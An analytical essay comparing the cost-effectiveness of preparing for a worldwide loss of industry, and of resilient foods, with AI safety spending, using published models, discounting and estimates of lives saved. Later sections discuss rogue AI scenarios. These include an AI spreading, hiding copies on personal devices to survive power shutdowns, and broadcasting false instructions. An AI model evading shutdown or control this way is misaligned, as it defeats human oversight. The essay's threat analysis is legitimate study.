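In the poll model, spending $30 million yields a benefit of 0.07% a year, which adds up over 25 years to about 1.75% of everything humanity could achieve. In the AI model, existential risk from AI totals about 5%. The poll model therefore implies that radios, leaflets and government plans would do about a third as much good as removing all existential risk from AI, which is a strong reason to doubt its inputs. In the Sandberg model, the corresponding benefit is 0.00017% a year, or about 0.0034% over 20 years.

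### Where the 76% and the 50% come from

The share of runs that preparation wins depends on how far apart the two medians are, compared with how uncertain both estimates are. If both results are lognormal, the share is

**Φ( ln(m₁/m₂) ÷ √(s₁² + s₂²) )**

Here m₁ and m₂ are the medians for preparation and AI safety, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the natural logarithms of the two estimates. Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. The 5th and 95th percentiles of a normal distribution are 3.29 standard deviations apart, so each s is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the published 95th percentile to the 5th, divided by 3.29.

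For the average dollar in the Sandberg model, the 95th percentile is 80 times the 5th, which gives s₁ = 1.33. For AI safety the ratio is about 600, which gives s₂ = 1.96. The combined spread is 2.37. The medians differ by a factor of 4.5, which has a natural logarithm of 1.5. Dividing 1.5 by 2.37 gives 0.63, and Φ(0.63) is 74%. The last dollar is worth a sixth of the average and the next dollar about 70 times the average, so the calculations for those two differ from this one only in the medians.

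| Dollar spent on preparation | Poll model, by formula | Poll model, published | Sandberg model, by formula | Sandberg model, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next dollar | 99.7% | 99+% | 99% | 99% |
| Average dollar | 94% | 95% | 74% | 76% |
| Last dollar | 84% | 88% | 45% | 50% |

Small differences like these are to be expected, because the figures are rounded and the distributions are only roughly lognormal. The calculation also shows why preparation, despite its fourfold advantage, comes out ahead in only three runs in four. The value of AI safety is so uncertain that it often exceeds the value of preparation by chance.

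### Winning most runs and losing on the mean

In the Sandberg model, the average dollar spent on preparation does more good than one spent on AI safety in 76% of the runs, yet its mean value is only a fifth as large. This is possible because AI safety's value is enormous in a few runs, which raises its mean. For example, if project A always protects one unit of value per dollar, while project B protects a tenth of a unit nine times out of ten and 50 units the tenth time, A wins 90% of the comparisons but B protects about five units on average.

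A donor who wants to do the most expected good should normally choose by the mean. Denkenberger and colleagues think the share of runs each option wins is likely to be more robust, because the ratio of means is sensitive to how uncertain each estimate is. But Bates warned, in his evaluation of *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*, that ranking options by their probability of being more effective can favour poor options with high uncertainty. Greater uncertainty pushes a poor option's share up towards 50%. Bates mentioned another ranking method, SUCRA, as a remedy, but with only two options it gives the same number as the share of runs won, so it would help only if the comparison included a third option, such as doing nothing.

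The Sandberg inputs give a mean of about 2×10⁻¹² for the average dollar of preparation. For the ratio of preparation to AI safety to be 0.2, the mean for AI safety must be about 10⁻¹¹, which is twice its published 95th percentile of 5×10⁻¹². A small number of extreme runs must therefore account for most of the AI safety mean. A lognormal distribution with the same percentiles would have a mean of only 1.4×10⁻¹². With that mean, the ratio would be about 1.6 in favour of preparation, and the poll model's ratio would rise from 100 to about 1,000.

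One possible cause is the number of safety researchers. *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*, which uses almost the same AI model, gives this input a normal distribution from 90 to 1,000 and then divides by it. A few draws will fall close to zero, and if a run draws 3 researchers instead of 500, each one appears about 170 times as productive. One divided by a normally distributed input has no defined mean, so the simulated average depends partly on how close to zero the nearest draw falls. In the food results too, the implied AI mean is well above the 95th percentile.

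If that is the cause, the 0.2 is little evidence about rare cases in which safety work is extremely valuable. The medians and the shares of runs barely depend on a few extreme draws, so they are the better guide to these two models. Going by the medians in the Sandberg model, the whole programme is somewhat better than AI safety, and the last dollar spent on it is slightly worse.

### The result for resilient foods

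The published abstract of *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes* reports similar confidence. In the version that uses ALLFED's survey, the next dollar spent on resilient foods is more cost-effective than spending on AI safety in 98% of runs, and the hundred-millionth dollar in 84%. With Sandberg's inputs, the figures are 99% and 93%.

By the mean estimates, the next dollar spent on resilient foods does 400 times as much good as one spent on AI safety in the survey version, and 100 times as much in Sandberg's. For preparation against industrial loss, the ratios are 5,000 and 20, so the two versions' results are much closer for food. Sandberg expected food research to prevent 20% of the long-term harm from a nuclear war and to stay useful for about 75 years. He expected preparation for industrial loss to prevent 3% of the long-term harm and to stay useful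 for 20 years. His doubts are therefore specific to plans that have to work without electricity or communications, and the favourable result for food does not resolve them.

### Better than AI safety, or better than nothing?

Bates had asked for a comparison with doing nothing because a project can beat AI safety and still waste money, or even do harm. The food paper had left out harmful effects on the grounds that both causes might have some and neither was obviously worse. Bates accepted that this might be mathematically reasonable, but pointed out that the paper would then recommend a harmful project whenever the alternative was more harmful. He thought it premature to move money from AI safety to resilient foods based on this paper alone.

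He also argued that "doing nothing" might go better than the authors assumed. If resilient foods would be cheap in a shortage, companies could make a lot of money from them and would have a reason to develop them without donations. This argument is weaker for industrial loss, because there is little profit in storing radios and leaflets for a time when banks and payment systems have stopped working.

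The models assume that preparation is better than nothing. The industry models use lognormal inputs, which are always positive, so preparation can't make the future worse in any run. In the poll model, moral hazard changes the result by only about 3%. The assumption is safe for stored instructions on clean water, but less obviously so for plans to move millions of people, which could start conflicts if governments carried them out badly.

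The reply compares resilient foods with Open Philanthropy's bar of $20 billion per basis point, or 0.05 basis points per billion dollars. It gives a median value of about 2×10⁻¹⁰ per dollar for spending $100 million on resilient foods, "or 500 basis points per $billion", which would be 10,000 times the bar.

The conversion is wrong. Multiplying 2×10⁻¹⁰ by a billion gives 0.2, or 20% of long-term value, which is 2,000 basis points and 40,000 times the bar of 0.05. The error may come from mixing figures from the two versions of the food model, since the midpoint of the published range is about 600 basis points per billion dollars in the survey version and 1,500 in Sandberg's. The conclusion still holds, because all of these figures are far above the bar.

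That bar is low, though. The 2021 study's midpoint for AI safety exceeds it by a factor of 40, and the average dollar of industrial-loss preparation in the Sandberg model exceeds it by a factor of 160. In his review of ways to set such thresholds, NunoSempere marks the use of other funders as a benchmark "Not really" recommended. Rethink Priorities' *Speedrun*, a quick 2022 assessment of pilot projects for resilient foods, used two much stricter bars of 2 and 10 basis points per billion dollars. The Sandberg model's average of 8 meets the first but falls slightly short of the second.

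### What outsiders have estimated since

Marie Buhl, who wrote the assessment for Rethink Priorities, considered a series of pilots that would show governments how to increase food production quickly in a nuclear winter. She assumed the series would cost $10 million to $100 million. She gave the pilots a 15–60% chance of leading to strong government or philanthropic plans, and thought such plans would remove 5–30% of the existential risk from a nuclear winter. She estimated a cost of $260 million per basis point, or about 4 basis points per billion dollars.

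Buhl put little weight on this number. She had spent 15 to 20 hours on the subject, and her simulation gave a different answer each time she ran it. She took the median of 11 runs, not counting those with a negative result. Her range, which she described as roughly a 70% confidence interval, runs from 0.4 to 450 basis points per billion dollars. Even so, she found ALLFED's estimates about 100 times as optimistic as hers, mainly because she put the existential risk from a full-scale nuclear war at 0.12–2%, whereas the range in ALLFED's survey was 1–90%. She also left out smaller food shortages, guessing that their contribution would be trivial.

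One reader of her assessment calculated that protecting the whole world from such food shocks would improve the long-term future by 38 basis points, with a range from −74 to 201. The reader also found that protecting a single country would do harm in expectation in 59 of the 145 countries studied. This result depends on the questionable assumption that the future goes worse if countries with poor social and economic conditions gain influence. But it shows that someone who allows for harm can get a negative answer, which the published models rule out.

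A second outside estimate appeared in 2026. *Introducing Impact List* presents a website that ranks philanthropists by the expected good their donations do. The site's creator relies heavily on language models for the estimates, and used them to assess ALLFED after Denkenberger objected that the site had classed it as ordinary disaster relief. The long-term estimate starts from Buhl's figure and assumes that a donation to a resilient-food organisation achieves a third as much per dollar as her pilots. It then assumes that good work in the wider category, including infrastructure and recovery planning, achieves half as much per dollar as that donation, or a sixth of Buhl's figure.

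Denkenberger disputed both reductions, neither of which is based on data. He argued that the next dollar should be worth more than Buhl's average because ALLFED has received so little money, and that ALLFED now plans cheaper pilots, such as growing plants in simulated nuclear-winter conditions. He also saw no reason to value the other work less, since ALLFED tries to divide its money so that an extra dollar would do as much good in one project as in another. His first argument is reasonable if the cheap pilots can persuade governments as well as the expensive ones would. The second is less convincing for industrial loss, where there is less evidence than for food.

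| What the money pays for | Basis points per billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Resilient foods, survey version, average dollar | 600 |
| Resilient foods, Sandberg's version, average dollar | 1,500 |
| Resilient-food pilots, Buhl's estimate | 4 |
| A resilient-food organisation, 2026 website | 1.3 |
| Other preparation and recovery work, 2026 website | 0.6 |
| Industrial-loss preparation, poll model, average dollar | 350 |
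| Industrial-loss preparation, Sandberg model, average dollar | 8 |
| AI safety, 2021 study | 2 |
| AI safety, 2026 website | 8 |

The figures from the 2021 study and the food paper are midpoints of their published ranges. On the website's numbers, AI safety is about six times as cost-effective as a resilient-food organisation and 13 times as cost-effective as other recovery work. This adds little independent evidence to Buhl's estimate, because the website's figures for preparation are hers, adjusted by two guesses. In the same discussion, Denkenberger acknowledged that the peer-reviewed papers favoured ALLFED with high probability but outside analyses were "closer to on par with AI Safety".

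None of these outsiders estimated the value of preparing for a loss of industry specifically, but Buhl's main disagreement would matter there too. The middle of her range for the existential risk from a nuclear war is about 0.5%. If a worldwide loss of industry removed 0.5% of long-term value instead of Sandberg's 7%, preparation would protect an average of about 0.5 basis points per billion dollars, a quarter of the 2021 midpoint for AI safety.

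## Expected lives saved in the present generation

For a donor who counts only people alive now, the harm of a collapse depends on how many people it kills, mostly through hunger. This donor can ignore whether civilisation would recover, which is the most important question in the long-term models.

For a donor who counts only the present generation, an industrial collapse is much closer to being as bad as extinction. If a worldwide loss of industry killed five billion of the world's 8.3 billion people, this donor would consider it 60% as bad. In the long-term models, it is 16% as bad according to the conference poll, 7% according to Sandberg, and perhaps 1% for someone who expects a good recovery. Leaving out future generations therefore makes a collapse about 4, 9 or 60 times as important relative to extinction, which strengthens the case for preparation most among people who were confident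 about recovery.

The loss of a tenth of industry also matters more when only present lives are counted. In the Sandberg model, its expected long-term harm is about a fiftieth of that from a worldwide loss. But if it caused a 10% food shortfall that killed 500 million people, Sandberg's probability of 0.4% a year would give two million expected deaths a year. A worldwide loss that killed five billion, with a probability of 0.09% a year, would give 4.5 million. Two million is a high estimate, though, because a regional blackout might cause a much smaller food shortage.

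### The published costs per life

In 2021 Denkenberger and colleagues compared several costs per expected life saved. A 1% chance of saving 100 people counts as one expected life.

| What the money pays for | Cost per expected life, as published by 2021 |
|---|---|
| AI safety | $16–12,000 |
| Resilient foods, counting only 10% food shortfalls | $0.20–400 |
| Resilient foods, counting only one country and nuclear winter | $1–20,000 |
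| Global health charities, from GiveWell | $900–7,000 |

The AI figure combines the model behind the long-term estimate with the assumption in *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes* that an AI catastrophe would kill nine billion people. At the 2021 midpoint of 2 basis points per billion dollars, a billion dollars would save 1.8 million expected lives at about $560 each. This estimate is somewhat generous to AI safety because the model covers a whole century, so many of the nine billion have not been born yet, and because an AI system might take control without killing everyone.

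The resilient-food figures exclude the cost of the food itself. The paper argues that including it might make the cost per life saved negative, because without resilient foods people would pay enormous prices for stored food.

Denkenberger and colleagues did not calculate a cost per life saved for preparing for industrial loss. They reasoned that because preparation was about as cost-effective as AI safety for the long-term future in the Sandberg model, it would probably also be competitive at saving lives, but added that this "requires future work". The inference is incomplete because two causes can protect equal amounts of long-term value and save very different numbers of people. In the interview *David Denkenberger on using paper mills and seaweed to feed everyone* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Denkenberger confirmed that the industry analysis covered only the long-term future. He also said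 that concern for the present generation was enough to justify investing against catastrophes such as nuclear winter.

Saving a life through global health now costs more than the low end of the 2021 range. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, updated in September 2025, gives average costs per life saved for grants made in 2022–2024 of $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for medicine that prevents malaria, $4,500 for cash incentives to vaccinate infants, and $5,500 for mosquito nets. Costs also vary within a programme. In a podcast, GiveWell put vitamin A supplements at $1,000 to $8,500 per life. GiveWell calls its cost-effectiveness numbers "extremely rough".

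Both large funders in this field have recently accepted less cost-effective grants because they expect to have more money. GiveWell (2026) lowered its minimum from 8 to 6 times the value of giving cash to very poor people, although most of what it funds is well above that. Coefficient Giving now accepts health grants that save a year of healthy life for $100, or $6,000 to save a child who would live another 60 healthy years.

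### A calculation for industrial loss

The cost per expected life is:

**cost ÷ (yearly probability × protection period × deaths without preparation × share of deaths prevented)**

The table applies this to a worldwide loss of industry, leaving out smaller events.

| Assumption | Cautious | Favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worldwide loss, per year | 0.05% | 0.3% |
| Protection period | 10 years | 25 years |
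| Deaths without preparation | 1 billion | 5 billion |
| Share of deaths prevented | 1% | 10% |
| Cost of the programme | $100 million | $30 million |
| **Expected lives saved** | **50,000** | **37.5 million** |
| **Cost per expected life** | **$2,000** | **$0.80** |

The cautious probability is the bottom of Sandberg's range, and the favourable one is the poll model's mean. The protection periods are the bottom and the mean of the poll model's range. The cautious cost comes from Denkenberger, who told Wiblin and Harris that the work would cost in the range of "something like $100 million". The death tolls are illustrative. The 1% is the bottom of Sandberg's range for long-term harm prevented, and the 10% is a quarter of the poll's 40%, which is doubtful.

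For AI safety, the expected number of lives saved is the reduction in existential risk multiplied by nine billion deaths. The comparison below uses the 2021 midpoint and the wider range of 1 to 20 basis points per billion dollars that seems defensible today.

| Existential risk removed by AI safety, per billion dollars | Cost per expected life, AI safety | Cautious preparation, times as good | Favourable preparation, times as good |
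|---|---|---|---|
| 1 basis point | $1,100 | 0.6 | 1,400 |
| 2 basis points | $560 | 0.3 | 700 |
| 20 basis points | $56 | 0.03 | 70 |

Preparation saves fewer lives per dollar than AI safety in every comparison under the cautious assumptions, and more in every comparison under the favourable ones. Sandberg's mean inputs, with three billion deaths, give an intermediate cost of about $31 per life. At that cost, preparation saves 18 times as many lives per dollar as AI safety at 2 basis points, and nearly twice as many at 20.

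These figures are for the average dollar of preparation, while the AI figures are for the next dollar. If donors have already spent $1 million on preparation and returns are logarithmic, the next dollar would save lives at about $90 each under the cautious assumptions. The cost per life would reach the $560 of AI safety once total spending was about $6 million, and the $4,500 of a typical GiveWell programme at nearly $50 million. Even a cautious donor could therefore justify a few million dollars of preparation, but not the whole $100 million.

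The share of deaths prevented is the weakest assumption, because the estimates from the poll and Sandberg were of long-term harm, and the programme might not reduce deaths by the same proportion. For example, a radio network could preserve civilisation in a country by helping its government stay in control, even if a third of the people still starved. Many people would also die before the next harvest, and the programme adds no food in that period. If it prevented only 0.1% of deaths, the cautious estimate of the cost would rise to $20,000 per life saved, several times the figure for GiveWell's charities.

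Many trials have measured whether malaria medicine and mosquito nets save children, so a donor can be fairly sure that a large gift will save someone. But under the cautious assumptions, there is a 99.5% chance that industry keeps running for the ten years and the money spent preparing for its collapse saves nobody. This makes no difference to a donor who cares only about expected lives, but many donors want more assurance.

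Wiblin suggested that this might explain ALLFED's trouble raising money, since donors focused on existential risk prefer to fund AI safety and donors who want to save lives today prefer work whose benefits are easier to prove. Denkenberger agreed that it was "a big part of it".

### What discounting does

Discounting means giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. One reason to discount is pure time preference, or caring less about people's welfare simply because it lies in the future. Many philosophers reject this because a death in 2060 is as bad for the person who dies as a death today.

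Someone who rejects pure time preference can still accept other reasons to discount. Money not spent now can earn a return, so a cost paid later is easier to bear. Future people may be richer, which makes an extra dollar less useful to them, although it hardly makes their deaths less bad. Some other disaster may also prevent a benefit from ever arriving.

In his evaluation of *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*, Bates objected that the paper appeared to use a discount rate of zero for both costs and benefits and never tested another. The paper defended this by citing longtermism, but Bates pointed out that pure time preference is only one part of a discount rate. He thought costs should be discounted whatever one believes about future welfare, and benefits probably should be too, and he warned that discounting could reverse the paper's conclusions. The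 authors replied that this would be valuable future work. Denkenberger and colleagues' industry paper also measures long-term value without discounting it.

The table discounts each expected life back to today and assumes that all the money is spent now. Discounting has a moderate effect on the value of lives saved in the next few decades.

| Discount rate | Preparation, cautious | Preparation, favourable | AI safety, risk spread evenly over 100 years | AI safety, catastrophe in 15 years |
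|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2,000 | $0.80 | $560 | $560 |
| 3% | $2,300 | $1.15 | $1,800 | $870 |
| 7% | $2,800 | $1.70 | $3,900 | $1,500 |

Discounting therefore tends to help preparation compared with AI safety, because preparation protects people only for the next 10 to 25 years. At a 7% discount rate, even the cautious version beats AI safety if the risk from AI is spread over a century, but not if the danger comes in 15 years. Bates's warning applies more to the comparison with global health, whose benefits mostly arrive within a few years.

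Discounting has a far larger effect on long-term value. At 3% a year, a life saved today counts about 2.6 million times as much as a life saved in 500 years, and a constant stream of value that lasted for ever would be worth only 33 times its annual value. This removes nearly all the reason for treating extinction as uniquely bad. At 3%, a collapse that destroyed everything of value for 200 years before civilisation recovered completely would be 99.7% as bad as extinction. At 1%, it would be 86% as bad.

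Even someone with no pure time preference has a reason to use a small positive discount rate, because humanity may go extinct. In the AI model, total existential risk is 16% over a century, or about 0.17% a year. If that risk never fell, humanity could expect to last only about 570 more years, and the same 200-year collapse would be almost 30% as bad as extinction. Humanity can therefore expect to last millions of years only if the risk eventually falls close to zero.

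### What governments should pay

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, and define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. From Ord's estimates, they calculate a risk of about 1.85% over the next decade. That gives the average American a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in that time, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

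They then apply the method that American agencies use for road safety and pollution rules. The agencies work out how much people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death, and from that derive a value for each life saved. The Department of Transportation uses a value of $11.8 million, with a low estimate of $7 million.

Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures costing up to $400 billion and assume that it lowers the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. This would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7%. About 80% of that benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive. The benefits are over 20 times the cost with the standard value of a life, a 3% discount rate and a risk reduction of half a percentage point, which Shulman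 and Thornley consider more realistic.

The assumed reduction in risk is a judgement, defended only as a low bar. Counting people worldwide, the package would save at least five million expected lives at a cost of up to $80,000 each. That is very good value for the American government but poor value for a GiveWell donor.

They use this argument partly to answer a problem with longtermism. If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, a government should demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in existential risk, and voters would not accept that. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify most of the best measures anyway. The main exception is what they call "pure longtermist goods", such as refuges where a few survivors could wait out a catastrophe and then rebuild. These would save too few people alive today to justify their cost. But if Americans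 were willing to pay $5 a year each for the sake of future generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them.

Industrial-loss preparation doesn't fit neatly into that category, because its purpose is to keep most people fed. Shulman and Thornley do not assess it, but their method is easy to apply. Under the cautious assumptions above, preparation would save 50,000 expected lives, about 2,000 of them American if deaths and help were spread evenly. At $7 million each, discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the American lives alone are worth about $7 billion, or 70 times the cost of the worldwide programme.

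Grid hardening could also pass a cost-benefit test. Suppose that $100 billion of protection halved the cautious estimate of a 0.05% yearly chance of a worldwide loss for 40 years, and that such a loss would kill one billion people. The protection would save ten million expected lives at $10,000 each, before counting the value of keeping the economy running. A donor could save lives for less with mosquito nets, but governments routinely pay hundreds of times as much to save a life on the roads.

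## How advanced AI and industrial collapse affect each other

Denkenberger and colleagues estimate the value of preparation and the value of AI safety in separate parts of their simulation, and neither part affects the other. If AI killed everyone in 2032, the models would still count radios stored today as protecting people until about 2050. In reality, advanced AI could make a loss of industry more or less likely, a collapse would delay advanced AI, and a government might cut the power to stop an AI system it had lost control of.

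### If AI arrives within five years

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. If it arrives in five years and immediately either kills everyone or makes society so capable that no blackout could last long, preparation bought today would protect people for only five years, a quarter or a fifth of the time the two models assume. If building the radios and testing the instructions took two years, only three years of protection would remain.

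Forecasts of when this will happen are decades apart. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that in 2027 a company will be better off with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic now makes AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI does some of the work. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

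The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expect a much longer wait for AGI. They think it is 80% likely to arrive this century. If it does, their median date is 2050, with a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

These dates imply very different protection periods. If AGI ended the need for preparation on the day it arrived, a programme built to last 25 years from 2027 would protect people for about 20 years on the experts' dates. If AGI instead had a 50% chance of arriving after one year and otherwise arrived after ten, the programme would protect people for an average of five or six years. The experts' dates are more likely to be too late than too early, since most forecasters had expected too little AI progress (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated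 it*). Someone who gives both forecasts some weight might assume 10 to 15 years of protection.

### Why preparation might stay useful

Governments or companies could slow AI down. Lifland and colleagues want them to, starting with an industry-wide pause. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Restricting one release would be a much weaker measure than a pause, because the company could keep developing its next system.

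Advanced AI could also leave the grid as fragile as before. A system that can do any office job can design a better transformer, but somebody still has to build and install thousands of them. People might also come to depend on AI more than they now depend on electricity. Gruetzemacher (2026) mentions in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that people could rely on AI for so long that they lose survival skills. If AI managed farms and food deliveries, a blackout would take away both the machines and the expertise. But a stored laptop could now hold an AI model that answers questions about ploughing or clean water offline, which would make preparation more useful.

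AI may also raise the yearly risk of industrial collapse. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey put the chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 62%, and superforecasters put it at 70%. The causes they named most often were cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure. Such an event could be far smaller than an industrial collapse, but it could start in the same systems. A shorter protection period matters less if the yearly risk is higher. For example, five years at a 0.5% yearly chance of collapse carry about the same total risk as 25 years at 0.1%.

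The survey also gives some evidence on whether rapid AI progress would remove other dangers. Experts estimated the chance, by 2100, of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert expects a 10% chance of one caused by AI and a 15% chance of one from any cause. If it progresses slowly, the chance from AI is 2%, and AI accounts for roughly 30% of the total, which implies a total of about 7%. Both cases leave about five percentage points for causes other than AI. Subtracting medians is crude, but it suggests that the experts don't expect rapid progress to make the world much safer from everything else.

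### Would a collapse make AI safer?

One reader of the 2019 draft pointed out that it left out the possibility that losing industry would improve humanity's long-term prospects. Safety research needs supercomputers much less than making AI more powerful does, so a collapse might give safety researchers time to catch up. The delay would matter little, because another thousand years is short for a species that could last for billions. The reader proposed a time capsule containing a supercomputer, in case humanity lost its industry but worked out how to make AI safe, then dropped the idea because it might give someone a reason to cause the collapse.

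Denkenberger agreed that a loss of industry could be beneficial, and said that the moral hazard input could allow for this. But he replied that a long delay would expose humanity to supervolcanoes and asteroids. He also said that nobody would do AI safety work if civilisation broke down, and that if only industry stopped, society could support far fewer researchers, who would "just be doing math on paper".

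The point about natural disasters is fairly weak, since a thousand years of exposure would add at most about one percentage point to the risk of extinction. The point about safety work is stronger, and has become more so since 2019, because much of today's research consists of experiments on capable models. Without electricity, researchers couldn't run those experiments or read most of the earlier results.

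A collapse could still help if the society that eventually recovered handled AI better than ours. Let p₁ be the existential risk from AI on our present course, p₂ the risk when a recovered society builds AI, and f the chance that the collapse ruins the future for some other reason. A collapse then multiplies expected long-term value by

**(1 − f) × (1 − p₂) ÷ (1 − p₁)**

The table sets f at 5% for illustration.

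| AI risk on our present course | AI risk after recovery | Effect of the collapse on long-term value |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | No change |
| 5% | 5% | 5% lower |
| 20% | 10% | 7% higher |
| 20% | 20% | 5% lower |
| 20% | 30% | 17% lower |

If the risk from AI is 5%, as in the AI model that Denkenberger and colleagues use, the benefit of a collapse could at most equal its harm, and only if the recovered society faced no danger from AI. Someone who puts today's risk at 20% could conclude either that a collapse would do more good than harm or the opposite. Delay also helps only if the outcome depends on how careful people are. If nobody can control a very powerful AI, the recovered society will fail too, and if control is easy, ours will succeed without the delay.

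A favourable result from the formula would still be a poor reason to welcome a collapse. The formula leaves out the billions of people who might die, and the gain to be weighed against those deaths depends on a guess about how a future society would behave. An agreed pause in AI development could provide the delay without the deaths, and safety researchers could keep working.

AI risk also lowers the value of preparation, because a civilisation that survives a blackout still has to survive AI. A 5% chance that AI destroys civilisation lowers that value only slightly, but a 50% chance halves it.

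### Who would build AI after a recovery

*Longtermist Consequences of a New Dark Age?* asks whether a collapse would prevent an AI disaster, postpone it by a century or so, or lead to a society with values so different from ours that much of what we care about would be lost even if that society made AI safe. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* suggests that a catastrophe's effects on political compromise and on the safety of later technology might matter more than its death toll or the risk of extinction.

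MacAskill expects a culture that has been through a catastrophe to be less cooperative, less trusting and less open-minded. OscarD (2026), in *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, thinks such a culture's values would probably be about as good as today's. He argues that cooperative communities may outlast those that loot. He also used the AI model Claude to list 74 historical civilisations, and counted about four in which democracy arose independently. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 36 separate groups of survivors would develop democracy is about 86%. If free institutions help an economy grow, the democratic group might also be the first to rebuild industry.

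OscarD calls the count weak evidence. He also argues that nuclear winter would probably do the least harm to Australia, New Zealand and southern South America, which are unusually democratic. That argument applies badly to a loss of industry, which would cut harvests most in the countries with the most industrialised farming, many of which are democracies.

*Odds of recovering values after collapse* asks readers to imagine 100 worlds that collapse and then regain today's technology, and to estimate how many would end up with better or worse values. One commenter guessed 55 better and 45 worse. The commenter was uncomfortable that a longtermist confident of better values might have to regard collapse as acceptable or even desirable, but a 55–45 guess is far from that confident.

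Denkenberger replied to OscarD that a recovery of values might come too late, after a dictatorship or AGI had already made worse ones permanent. The important values are therefore the ones people hold when they build AI. Matt Putz suggests that if the collapse came after AGI, a later society would learn early on that its predecessors had built something like it. That would change how governments approached the technology and might make the problem easier. Survivors of a collapse before AGI would have less to learn from, since they would know that AI had become powerful but not what AGI would have led to.

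### AI and war

AI could cause a loss of industry through war as well as through cyberattacks. OscarD describes a scenario in which a country falls behind in the race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and starts a war that turns nuclear. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should prioritise avoiding a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, however fast the technology develops. ALLFED also warns that the race could make nuclear war more likely. In its median scenario, a full-scale war between NATO and Russia disrupts a third to a half of world industry, and smoke in the atmosphere cuts harvests by about 35%.

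Work that eases tensions in the AI race would therefore reduce both risks, but the published models don't count the blackouts it might prevent among the benefits of AI safety. Some safety measures could have the opposite effect. OscarD gives the example of sabotaging a rival's AGI project, which could give safety researchers more time but might also start a war.

### Cutting the power to stop a rogue AI

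Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers what the United States could do by itself if an AI system had spread around the world and threatened humanity. One option is to disable the AI's computers with electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons exploded at high altitude. He estimates that covering the continental United States with a strong enough pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. One or two weapons might black out a country by damaging its grid, but destroying computers directly is harder. Metal walls without windows weaken the pulse about tenfold, so many data centres might survive. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but Vermeer doubts it would fully work.

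Gruetzemacher proposes a series of escalating responses, from isolating a single system to shutting down power and production. He would reserve the last step for a threat to human control, because the shutdown would probably disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people. The shutdown might also have to last a long time, because the AI could hide copies of itself on personal devices and restart when the power came back. Operators would have to remove the copies before restoring power, or keep the networks disconnected.

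Preparation could contribute directly to AI safety. Leaders who expect a shutdown to kill billions may hesitate until it is too late, and Gruetzemacher argues that they would be more willing to act if people could survive it. He considers food the easiest place to start because Denkenberger and others have already done much of the research. He adds that a credible threat of shutdown might deter an AI system from trying to take control.

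Denkenberger and colleagues mention a deliberate shutdown as a possible cause of the loss of industry, but their estimate leaves out the benefit of being prepared for one. That benefit could be significant. Suppose the existential risk from AI is 5%, cutting the power is the only way to stop one such catastrophe in 100, and a $50 million programme raises the chance that leaders do so in time by ten percentage points. Preparation would then remove half a basis point of existential risk, or 10 basis points per billion dollars, slightly more than the 8 that the Sandberg model gives for all the other benefits of preparation. But ten percentage points is generous. If preparation prevented only 3% of the harm, as Sandberg expects, a leader facing billions of deaths would have little reason to decide differently. If the programme raised the chance by one point instead, the benefit would fall to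 1 basis point per billion dollars.

Making a shutdown easier for leaders to order also makes it easier to order one by mistake. Participants in RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise played senior American officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and working out who was behind the attack emerged as a key need. A government that blamed the wrong culprit could cause the collapse that preparation is meant to soften. The radio network would also need protection, since an AI with its own power supply could broadcast false instructions in a familiar voice.

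### Funding both

The usual argument for funding both causes is that they form a portfolio, and its strongest basis is diminishing returns. If returns are logarithmic, a funder does the most expected good by dividing the money so that the next dollar would do equal good in either cause. The published ratios then imply spending one dollar on preparation for every 1,500 on AI safety in the Sandberg model, and one for every six in the poll model. Both models therefore support some spending on preparation, though the Sandberg model supports very little.

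The reader who raised the possibility of a beneficial collapse also argued that anyone willing to spend $3 billion on AI safety must value the world at $3 billion or more, so a 1% chance of saving it is worth at least $30 million. The reader concluded that causes like preparation deserve at least 1% of the AI safety budget. However, this conclusion depends on the assumed 1% chance. Under the poll model, the programme would protect about 1.75% of long-term value, but under the Sandberg model it would protect only 0.0034%, so the same reasoning shows only that it is worth at least $100,000.

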